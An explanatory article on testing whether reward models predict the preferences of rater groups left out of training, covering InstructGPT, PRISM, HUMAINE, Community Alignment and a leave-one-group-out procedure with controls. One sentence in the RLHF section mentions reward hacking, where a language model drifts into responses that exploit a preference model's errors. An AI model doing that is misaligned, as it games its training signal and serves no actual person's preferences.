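# Do preference models generalize to held-out groups of raters?

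## What a preference model learns, and what it means to leave a group of raters out

A preference model, or reward model, takes a prompt and an AI system's response to it and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers fit the model to the choices of a limited set of raters (also called annotators or labelers), then use it to train or grade AI systems on behalf of everyone who will use them. One way to test whether the model also predicts the choices of people unlike those raters is to leave a whole group of raters out of the training data and measure how well the model predicts that group's choices.

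OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind while developing InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) split their labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a 6-billion-parameter preference model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They ran the whole procedure from three random starting points. The models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the choices made by held-out labelers, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training set. An appendix swaps these two figures, but the main text must have them right, because it describes the held-out result as a small decrease, and the swapped figures would mean that the models predicted new labelers better than the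 ones they were trained on. Both figures should be judged against the rate at which two training labelers agreed with each other, which was only 72.6 ± 1.5%.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers checked how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognize offensive speech. The cut-offs were soft, at about 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the data was in English.

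The loss of 2.8 points was measured on people whom one company hired and screened in one way. A candidate whose taste in answers differed greatly from the researchers' would probably have failed the ranking part of the test, so the screening will have removed some of the variation that a held-out test is meant to detect. The five groups also didn't represent different kinds of labelers. Ouyang and colleagues report only one criterion for the split, an equal amount of data, so no fold (one part of the data, set aside for testing while the rest is used for training) consisted of, say, all the Bangladeshi labelers. The researchers limit their claim to held-out labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers".

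OpenAI also recruited a second set of labelers from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. This suggests that InstructGPT also appeals to people who didn't help train it, but it is weaker evidence that the preference model generalizes. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and when one model is so strongly favored, differences in taste between the groups are hard to detect.

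The screening addressed a problem from an earlier OpenAI project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked contractors to pick the best of four texts, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the contractors only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it, because success would show only that the model fitted those people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained labelers to agree with the researchers and reached 77% agreement between the two groups, slightly above the 73% among the researchers themselves. This solved the quality-control problem, but it also made the labelers more alike, which makes a held-out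 labeler easier to predict.

### From choices to scores

A preference model is trained on pairwise comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which one the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. To produce comparisons faster, InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

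To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

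Developers normally build a preference model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

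The formula has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback, in which every rater's choices come from the same underlying mechanism. If 80% of raters always prefer A and the other 20% always prefer B, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the model ranks A first. That ranking is wrong for everyone in the smaller group, even though the group was in the training data. Dropping the group would make the model more confident but leave its ranking of this pair unchanged. A model can therefore have low accuracy on a group because the group was outnumbered in the training data or because it was absent from it, and a test that leaves groups out has to distinguish these two causes.

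Once trained, the preference model stands in for the raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward responses that score well. The algorithm also penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because the language model can otherwise drift into responses that exploit errors in the preference model, which researchers call reward hacking. This matters for left-out groups too, because the algorithm optimizes the learned scores rather than anyone's actual opinions.

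Developers still work this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model, takes all the rewards in its RLHF stage from an openly available preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The prompts come from a dataset that includes human preference labels, but the recipe uses those labels only to analyze the data, so human judgment enters that stage only through a model that someone else trained. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and therefore relies on the same assumption that raters are interchangeable.

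### New prompts, new raters, new groups

Every developer tests a preference model on data left out of its training, but the kind of data varies. Reported "held-out accuracy" can refer to accuracy on any of three kinds.

A preference model is usually tested on how well it predicts its training raters' choices on new prompts. A harder test is to predict the choices of new raters recruited from the same pool in the same way. The hardest is to predict the choices of a group with no members among the training raters, such as people from a certain country or age band.

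In the table below, six raters belong to three groups, and each has judged responses to four prompts.

| Rater | Group | New prompts | New raters, same pool | New group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | train on prompts 1–3, test on 4 | train on 1–3 | train on 1–3 |
| 2 | A | train on prompts 1–3, test on 4 | test on 4 | train on 1–3 |
| 3 | B | train on prompts 1–3, test on 4 | train on 1–3 | train on 1–3 |
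| 4 | B | train on prompts 1–3, test on 4 | train on 1–3 | train on 1–3 |
| 5 | C | train on prompts 1–3, test on 4 | train on 1–3 | test on 4 |
| 6 | C | train on prompts 1–3, test on 4 | test on 4 | test on 4 |

In both the fourth and fifth columns, the model is trained on the choices of four people, and rater 6 is not one of them. The four include rater 5, who is in the same group as rater 6, only in the fourth column. If accuracy on rater 6 is lower in the fifth column than in the fourth, the drop reflects what the model had learned from the rest of group C. The held-out-group gap is this drop averaged over many raters, with equal amounts of training data.

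Much recent work tests only on new raters from the same pool. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which develops preference models that adapt to individuals, split 1,286 PRISM participants at random into equal halves, trained on one half and tested on both. Its baseline, a Bradley-Terry model that gives each response one score for everybody, was right on 64.0% of new pairs from the people it had trained on and 61.0% of pairs from the held-out people. On a second dataset, in which 40 paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, the baseline scored 60.0% on both halves when it had 100 examples per training worker. With 150 examples, it did slightly better on the held-out workers (64.3%) than on the training workers (63.2%).

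Even the three-point drop on PRISM may overstate how much accuracy falls because the raters are new. Bose and colleagues also scored the existing preference model that theirs was built on, before any fitting to PRISM participants. That model had not been fitted to raters in either half, yet it scored 58.8% on the first half and 57.3% on the second. About half of the drop therefore seems to come from which people were in which half. Any comparison between different people carries this risk, which is why it helps to follow the same raters across conditions, as with rater 6.

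Other studies use the same kind of split. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a preference model on 1,113 PRISM participants and measured 64.00% accuracy on 278 others. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divided the participants of both PRISM and the Reddit dataset into equal seen and unseen groups. "Unseen users" in this literature are new individuals, but each test set has roughly the same mixture of people as its training set. None of the three studies therefore shows how well a preference model would work for a kind of person who was missing from training.

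A leave-one-group-out test is designed to show that. It is a form of cross-validation, which divides data into folds and tests on each in turn. In this version, each fold contains all the ratings from one group of raters. The procedure is as follows.

1. Assign every rater to exactly one group by some attribute fixed in advance, such as country of residence.
2. Pick one group and remove all its members' ratings from the data.
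3. Train a preference model from the same starting point and with the same settings as for every other fold, using only the remaining raters.
4. Give the model the removed group's comparisons, and count the share in which the response that the rater chose has the higher score. That share is the accuracy on the held-out group.
5. Put the group back, remove the next one, and train again from the start, until each group has had its turn.

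With five groups, the result is five models and five accuracies. These models are for estimating how well a model predicts the preferences of people left out of its data; a developer would release one trained on everyone. An accuracy from step 4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the model loses on any new people. A random-group control measures that loss by running the same test on randomly drawn groups. The InstructGPT experiment followed steps 2 to 5, but the raters in each group shared no known attribute, so its 2.8-point loss is closer to what such a control would measure than to the loss from leaving out a distinct population.

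### Pluralistic alignment and its three forms

The wider aim of such tests is pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems that serve or represent people with different values and preferences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that RLHF as usually practiced fits an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise rather than information. They distinguish three ways a system could do better, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

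An *Overton* pluralistic system shows the range of reasonable answers. It would lay out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for keeping the streets as they are. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of positions the public considers acceptable at a given time. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult, and a careless choice produces false balance.

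A *steerable* system adapts to a chosen perspective. If told to give priority to people with limited mobility, it should answer accordingly. Steering by a broad label, such as a nationality, risks caricature because the label can hide differences among the people it describes.

A *distributional* system gives answers that match a population's spread of views. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, its answers should fall in those proportions when it is asked many times. Such a system is better suited to simulating public opinion than to giving everyday advice, since it would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

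A leave-one-group-out test measures none of these directly, because it examines the preference model and not the answers of the system trained with it. It does bear on whose preferences define success, a question that Wu and Bodhwani add to all three. They give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second is wrong about both groups, but its overall prediction of 50% matches the whole population exactly. Accuracy averaged over a pool of raters can similarly hide a small group's poor score behind a large group's good one, so accuracy in a leave-one-group-out test needs to be reported for each group.

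## Choosing the groups and finding data that can be split by them

A leave-one-group-out test covers one attribute at a time. If the folds are age bands, the result doesn't show how well the model generalizes across countries or religions. The choice of attribute should therefore depend on whom the AI system will affect. A company that trains on American raters and sells in Brazil and India should hold out countries, while a hospital planning a chatbot for its patients has more reason to hold out older people.

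It also makes sense to hold out people whom developers usually fail to recruit, such as older people and people without degrees. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles what five early projects, including InstructGPT, reported about their raters. Two of the five used only people living in the United States, and one used only people living in the United Kingdom. In three of the projects, none of the raters who gave their age was 65 or over, and in the other two the share was 3% or less. The share without a university degree ranged from zero to about a third.

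### Which attributes go with different preferences

Holding out a group matters less if its members want the same things as everyone else. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how preferences differ across demographic groups in HUMAINE, an evaluation run by the recruitment platform Prolific. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 language models. Each participant picked a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers ranked the models within each demographic group and measured how far each model's rank differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans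 aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of each shift must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically. Without the same figure for randomly drawn groups, it is hard to tell how much of the 1.3 and the 1.5 is real. Noise is less likely to explain why age produced a larger shift than the other two attributes, because the 22 groups were of similar size (1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each) and noise should have affected all three attributes about equally. A more serious worry is that participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things. HUMAINE also did not stratify its sample by gender or education, so its results can't show how those compare with age.

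Petrova and colleagues trained no preference model, and a shift in ranks between groups doesn't convert directly into a drop in accuracy on a held-out group. Suppose younger people prefer model A to model B 52% of the time and older people do so 48% of the time. The two models' ranks reverse between the age groups, but a preference model that always favors A is only four points less accurate on the older group than on the younger one.

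Kirk and colleagues found even larger shifts in model rankings between regions in PRISM. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia. But only 60 of the 1,500 participants were born in Asia, and even random samples of 100 people gave very unstable rankings, so these shifts are weak evidence about preferences in Asia or Africa.

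Another of their experiments comes closer to a leave-one-group-out test. They selected the model that a sample of participants rated highest on average, then checked how well it suited other people. When the ratings came from 100 white Americans instead of 100 people from a representative sample, the population as a whole appeared to do better, but non-white participants did worse. This shows that excluding a group can harm that group, but because the selection was among finished models, it doesn't show how badly a preference model would predict the excluded group's choices.

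Other studies have looked for demographic differences and found none. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced HumT, which measures how human a text sounds by using GPT-2 to compare the probability of the text following "he said" or "she said" with the probability of it following "it said". In PRISM, the responses people preferred sounded about 4% less human than those they rejected. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters judged which of two actions was preferable in written scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Every recorded demographic group chose actions that displayed a given trait at a similar rate.

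These findings are compatible with HUMAINE. People of all ages may dislike a chatty tone and still disagree about length, detail or politics. Cheng and colleagues also report no effect sizes for individual groups, so they could have missed a modest difference in a small group. The result on traits is an average over many scenarios, and two groups can have the same average while making different choices. If each group picks the assertive action half the time but in opposite scenarios, a preference model trained on one group would be wrong about the other every time. For raters in the US and UK, age is the best attribute to test first, but the evidence is too limited to rule out the others.

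Researchers can group raters by preference instead of demographics, for example by holding out everyone who likes short answers. But if they identify those people from the same choices that the model must later predict, a performance gap is almost guaranteed, because the groups were built to disagree. In PRISM, before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and agreement with their own values. Nearly all wanted factual answers, but their ratings for agreement with their values varied widely around a mean of 54 out of 100. Folds built from these survey answers would avoid the problem, because they would not depend on the choices used for scoring.

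### Small groups and overlapping attributes

Group size often determines which groups can be used. Only nine countries have more than 50 residents in PRISM, and the tenth, Spain, has 18. The sample includes 762 non-religious people and 487 Christians, but only 31 Muslims and five Hindus.

The 1,396 participants who held conversations rated about 19 sets of responses each, so a group of 31 people supplies roughly 600 comparisons, counting one per set. If a preference model is right 60% of the time, 600 comparisons give a 95% margin of error of about four points either way, which is wider than the 2.8-point loss in the InstructGPT experiment. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 2,300 comparisons, or 120 people. Among countries of residence, only the US (386 people) and the UK (340) have that many. Every age band does except 65 and over, which has 106, and Black and Hispanic participants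 are just numerous enough, with 122 each. These estimates are optimistic because the calculation assumes that one person's choices are independent of each other.

Merging small groups makes them large enough to test on, but the merged group's label can be misleading. Kirk and colleagues warn that 94% of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants come from Israel, so a fold called "the Middle East" would mostly test generalization to Israelis. Ethnicity labels can mislead too, because the researchers had to sort participants' 264 different self-descriptions into categories. One version of the "Other" category combines Indigenous people with Middle Eastern and Arab people, who have no obvious reason to share preferences.

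Attributes also overlap. PRISM has 61 residents of Israel and 42 Jewish participants, and many people are probably in both groups. Lower accuracy on a held-out Israeli fold could therefore come from nationality, religion or both.

Intersections, such as older women in one country, are harder still. If age and gender were spread evenly across PRISM's countries, the dataset would contain about 12 women aged 65 or over living in the UK and two living in Mexico. The actual UK number may be higher, because Kirk and colleagues matched the UK sample to the census, but it would still be too small for a fold. A workable compromise is to hold out everyone aged 65 or over and report accuracy separately for women and men. This would show whether the model predicts older women's preferences less accurately than older men's when it is trained on no older people, but not how accurately it predicts their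 preferences when only older women are left out.

HUMAINE deals with overlap statistically. Its participants each have an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, and the analysis estimates a separate adjustment for each. For a given participant, the advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's general skill, and u is the sum of the adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The √3 keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one. Giving each attribute its own adjustment separates the influence of age from that of ethnicity even when the two are correlated in the sample. But because the adjustments are added together, being over 55 changes a model's score by the same amount for Black and white participants, so the analysis would miss a taste that exists only among older Black participants.

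### What the available datasets permit

Raters can be split into groups only if the data records who they were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract descriptions of raters from 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks. For tasks published from 2022 onward, the share whose papers reported each attribute was as follows.

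| Attribute of the raters | Share of tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|
| Education | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 14.7% |
| Gender | 8.3% |
| Age | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.7% |

Reporting has improved since 2018–2021, when papers gave ages for only 0.8% of tasks. The figure for education is probably too high, because the extraction rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. The audit covers every kind of annotation, and comparisons and preference judgments make up only about a seventh of the total. Its keyword search favored papers that emphasize human annotation, so reporting in the wider literature may be worse.

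A leave-one-group-out test needs a rater identifier on every comparison, linked to that rater's attributes. A summary in a paper isn't enough, because knowing that 22% of the raters were Filipino doesn't show which comparisons they made. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), public datasets typically contain prompts, responses and a label for the preferred response, often with a timestamp, but rater identifiers are not reliably available. Demographic information as detailed as PRISM's is also rare, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

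The main candidates differ in what they allow.

| Dataset | What raters did | Raters | Raters per item | Use in a leave-one-group-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Scored responses in their own conversations | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 1 | Folds by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education or country, but groups never judge the same pair |
| Community Alignment | Chose the best of four responses | 3,603 people in five countries | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Folds by country, age, gender or ethnicity, with some shared items |
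| MultiPref | Compared two responses | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 (two of each) | Folds by expertise |
| HelpSteer2 | Scored responses from 1 to 5 | No identities | 3 to 5 | No folds, only an estimate of disagreement |
| DICES | Judged the safety of conversations | People with recorded demographics | Several | Folds for a safety classifier, not a preference model |
| D3CODE | Judged the offensiveness of texts | People in different countries | Several | Folds for an offensiveness classifier, not a preference model |

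PRISM describes its raters in the most detail. After the survey, participants held up to six conversations, some on any subject and others on their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In later turns, the participant scored two answers from the model whose first answer had scored highest. Researchers can turn these scores into preference pairs by treating the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

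The drawback is that participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else rated the answers. Older participants asked about elections and travel more often than younger ones. A preference model could thus be less accurate on a held-out age group because that group's prompts were harder, even if its tastes were the same as other groups'. Researchers also can't directly measure how often two members of a group would agree on a pair, which they need to estimate the ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach. They can't identify distinctive pairs either, on which most of one group prefers one response and most people outside it prefer the other. Some participants asked nearly the same thing, and one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people, but such clusters are too small to replace shared items.

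Meta's Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), has that overlap. Its raters live in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 2,215 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The median rater made 67 comparisons. Ten raters on a prompt are enough to reveal disagreement but too few to establish the majority view in each of several groups. Country and language are also hard to separate, because holding out Brazil also removes the Portuguese data.

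MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters for every pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual judgments behind both datasets, which had previously been public only in aggregate. They set aside cases in which raters had at most slight preferences, and found that raters favored different responses on 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. Length was the most common cause they identified, contributing to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release had excluded samples with high disagreement, which is wrong for a test of group differences because it removes the pairs on which groups are most likely to differ.

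DICES and D3CODE can show whether one group's judgments of harm predict another's. But their raters assess one item at a time, and a person who considers two responses equally safe may still strongly prefer one.

### When the responses are too alike

A dataset with many well-described raters can still miss differences between groups if the responses don't differ in ways the groups disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both responses are secular, neither group's choice reveals this preference.

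To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had written or selected three of the four to differ along two dimensions of values from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Every country had people in all four combinations of these values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of the human scores fell.

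Sampling more answers from a model did little to help. A set of four answers included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one that favored survival values 30% of the time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. They do this by asking a single model to write four responses together and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%, and the share with one that favored survival values to 53%. Community Alignment uses the method for three of the four responses in each opening turn, and the fourth is a Llama model's default answer.

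They also tested whether the choice of responses affects what a model can learn. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o pick the response closer to a given value and trained Llama models on those choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained ones in only about half of comparisons, roughly the rate expected by chance. With negatively correlated responses, they did so in about 70% to 90%. The experiment used GPT-4o in place of human raters and held out no group, so it tests whether a preference can be learned at all, which is a precondition for measuring how well it carries over to new people.

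Similar responses can hide a held-out-group gap in the same way. Suppose a preference model predicts religious raters' choices between two secular answers with 65% accuracy, whether or not religious raters were in its training data. When one answer is religious and the other secular, its accuracy is 60% if they were in the data and 40% if they were not. If one pair in 20 has that contrast, the overall gap is one point, which most tests would miss. If half the pairs have it, the gap is ten points, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of pair is unchanged.

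Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this limit in PRISM, whose models had already been tuned to particular norms before participants saw them. A small gap on PRISM is therefore weak evidence that a preference model would work on a wider range of answers. Community Alignment, by contrast, presents differences in values more often than people meet them in ordinary use, so it could overstate the everyday harm of leaving a group out.

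## Building the folds and the comparisons that make the result interpretable

Suppose a preference model trained without any Brazilian raters predicts 72% of Americans' choices but only 66% of Brazilians'. The lack of Brazilians in the training data might explain the difference, but the Brazilians in this dataset might also be harder for any model to predict, because they disagree more with one another or ask harder questions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to train a second model on data that includes some Brazilians and test both models on the same people.

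Groups differ in how predictable their ratings are. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how 5,002 Americans rated the toxicity of online comments. They scored the models by F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that here gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. The baseline model scored 62.2 on women's ratings and 68.0 on men's, even though the data included more women (2,450) than men (2,116). Most comments had ratings from only five people, so men and women had largely rated different comments. The researchers therefore compared models only within each group.

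*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on data unlike their training data, describes a starker case. Models were trained to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. They did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training models specifically on the worst-served groups didn't narrow the disparities. The most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the records for these groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing, and more data from a group can't fix that kind of problem.

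For most of the benchmark, the researchers tried to keep the test data fixed and change only the training data. One task was to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training photos from Europe and test photos from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect, so a model might do worse on North American photos wherever its training photos came from. The researchers trained another model on photos from both continents and tested both models on the North American ones. Accuracy was 63.3% with the mixed training set and 49.6% with the European one. The held-out-group gap comes from the same comparison, with groups of raters in place of continents.

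### The procedure

The numbers in these steps are invented. A dataset has 1,000 raters, 200 of them in group D, and each rater has made at least 18 comparisons.

1. Set aside a fifth of D's members (40 people) as test raters, and fix the prompts on which to test them. Remove those prompts from all the training data, whoever rated the responses.
2. Train a model with D. Use 15 comparisons from each of the other 160 members of D and from each of the 800 people outside D, which makes 14,400.
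3. Train a model without D. Use 18 comparisons from each of the 800 people outside D, which also makes 14,400. Keep the starting model and the settings the same.
4. Score both models on the test raters. Accuracy with D minus accuracy without D is the held-out-group gap for these 40 people. Rotate the test raters until every member of D has had a turn, and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with groups of 200 people drawn at random.
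6. Estimate the ceiling for D from how often its members agree with one another.
7. Repeat all of this for every other group, and train each model several times from different random seeds.

*WILDS* shows why one training seed isn't enough. In a medical task with test images from a different hospital, accuracy averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of several points, in either direction, between two runs.

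Step 1 removes prompts as well as people because many published splits separate only one of the two. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict individual people's ratings of texts, and used two splits. One held out the test texts but allowed the same raters in training and test. The other held out the test raters but allowed the same texts, which suited their aim of simulating a new person's ratings. In a leave-one-group-out test, however, if most of D prefers response A on a shared pair, a model trained with D could memorize that preference, and the gap would overstate how much the model had learned about D's tastes in general.

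*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) keeps training and test texts separate but lets some raters appear in both sets. It too describes its evaluation as a test on "unfamiliar annotators." A score from such a split combines results for raters the model trained on with results for raters new to it. Wu and Bodhwani add that differently named datasets can draw on the same survey, so researchers who train on one and test on another should check for overlap.

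The exclusion can also be incomplete if researchers start from an existing preference model, because people like those in D may have helped to train it. Step 3 would then remove only part of their influence. Researchers should also use raters outside D to choose settings such as the learning rate, because tuning on D's choices would give D some influence over the model that is supposed to exclude it.

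The gap also depends on how much of the training data comes from D, which is about 17% in step 2. If the model matches the other 83% wherever the two groups disagree, the gap will be close to zero even though both models predict D's preferences badly. Training a third model only on members of D would show how well a model could do without having to fit anyone else. *WILDS* recommends that comparison in principle, but none of its datasets had enough data from the test population to make it. Where D is too small, researchers can at least raise its share to half and see whether accuracy on the test raters improves.

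### What random groups control for

Removing any 200 people from the data may reduce accuracy, whoever they are. In the example, both training sets contain 14,400 comparisons, but the model with D learns from 960 people and the model without D from only 800, who cover fewer topics and tastes. Repeating the comparison with random groups of 200 people in place of D measures how much accuracy is lost for this reason.

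If researchers could match the number of people as well as the number of comparisons, random groups should lose nothing on average, because the members of a random group are interchangeable with the people who replace them. The control matters more when one of the training sets includes the test raters' own earlier choices, as in the InstructGPT experiment. Random groups then also show how much accuracy falls just because the people are new. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) calls performance on new people from the same population "inter-user generalisation", and warns that this population may not represent the people who will use the system. Comparing D with random groups is a way to check whether it does.

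The simplest way to form random groups is to shuffle the group labels among the raters, which keeps the group sizes the same. Orlikowski and colleagues did this in their 2023 toxicity study, although they held no group out. One version of their model had an extra layer for each age band, which could capture whatever the raters in that band had in common. For raters aged 18 to 24, the extra layers raised the score from 59.4 to 60.4, but the score was 60.5 when the researchers assigned raters to the bands at random. None of these differences was statistically significant. Without the shuffled version, readers could easily have credited age with an improvement that did not depend on it.

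In the invented example, accuracy on D's test raters is 70% when the training data includes other members of D and 66% when it includes none, a gap of 4 points. The control, holding out random groups, lowers accuracy by 1 point on average, so about 3 of the 4 points are associated with membership in D.

The spread of the random groups' results also matters, not just their average. If some random groups lost 5 points and others gained 3, D's loss of 4 would be unremarkable, so the result also needs a confidence interval. The extra 3 points D lost relative to the random groups' average are associated with membership in D, but don't necessarily come from its members' preferences. If D is a country, its members may share a language, favorite topics and the week they did the work. Members of a random group don't have these things in common, so subtracting that group's loss doesn't remove their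 effects.

### The ceiling

An accuracy of 70% could be excellent for a group whose members often disagree and poor for a group whose members nearly always agree. Suppose a share p of the group prefers response A to response B. A model that gives each response one score does best by siding with the majority:

best possible accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)

Two randomly chosen members agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

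rate of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Share of the group preferring A | Best possible accuracy | Agreement between two members |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 80% of a group prefers A, a model that always predicts A matches a member's choice 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen members agree only 68% of the time, because each has a one in five chance of being in the minority. A preference model that matches the rate of agreement between raters may therefore still have a lot of room to improve.

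How much room there is depends on how the disagreement is distributed over the pairs. An average agreement of 68% gives a ceiling of 80% if every pair splits 80 to 20, but only 68% if the group is unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In general, if a is the average rate of agreement, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For the InstructGPT labelers, who agreed 72.6% of the time, the ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%.

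Researchers could try to narrow this range by measuring the majority's share on each pair directly, but with few raters the estimate comes out too high. If a group is evenly divided on a pair and five of its members judge it, at least three will agree, and the majority's share will average 69%. The pair would then seem fairly predictable, even though no model could do better than chance on it. The rate at which two raters agree doesn't have this bias, so for small groups it is safer to report that rate and the range it implies.

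The ceiling helps interpret the 70% and 66% in the example. If D's ceiling is 72%, the model trained with D has learned nearly everything it could about the group, and the model trained without D misses a large part of that. If the ceiling is 85%, both models miss most of what there is to learn, perhaps because the other raters outnumber D even when D is included. A conditioned model, which also receives information about the rater, could exceed these ceilings by predicting which members belong to the minority.

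### Different questions or different judgments

The 3 points could arise because D's members ask about different topics, which are rare in the training data when D is held out, or because they judge the same responses differently. Developers could fix a shortage of topics by collecting prompts on them and asking anyone to rate the responses, but if the judgments differ, they need ratings from D itself.

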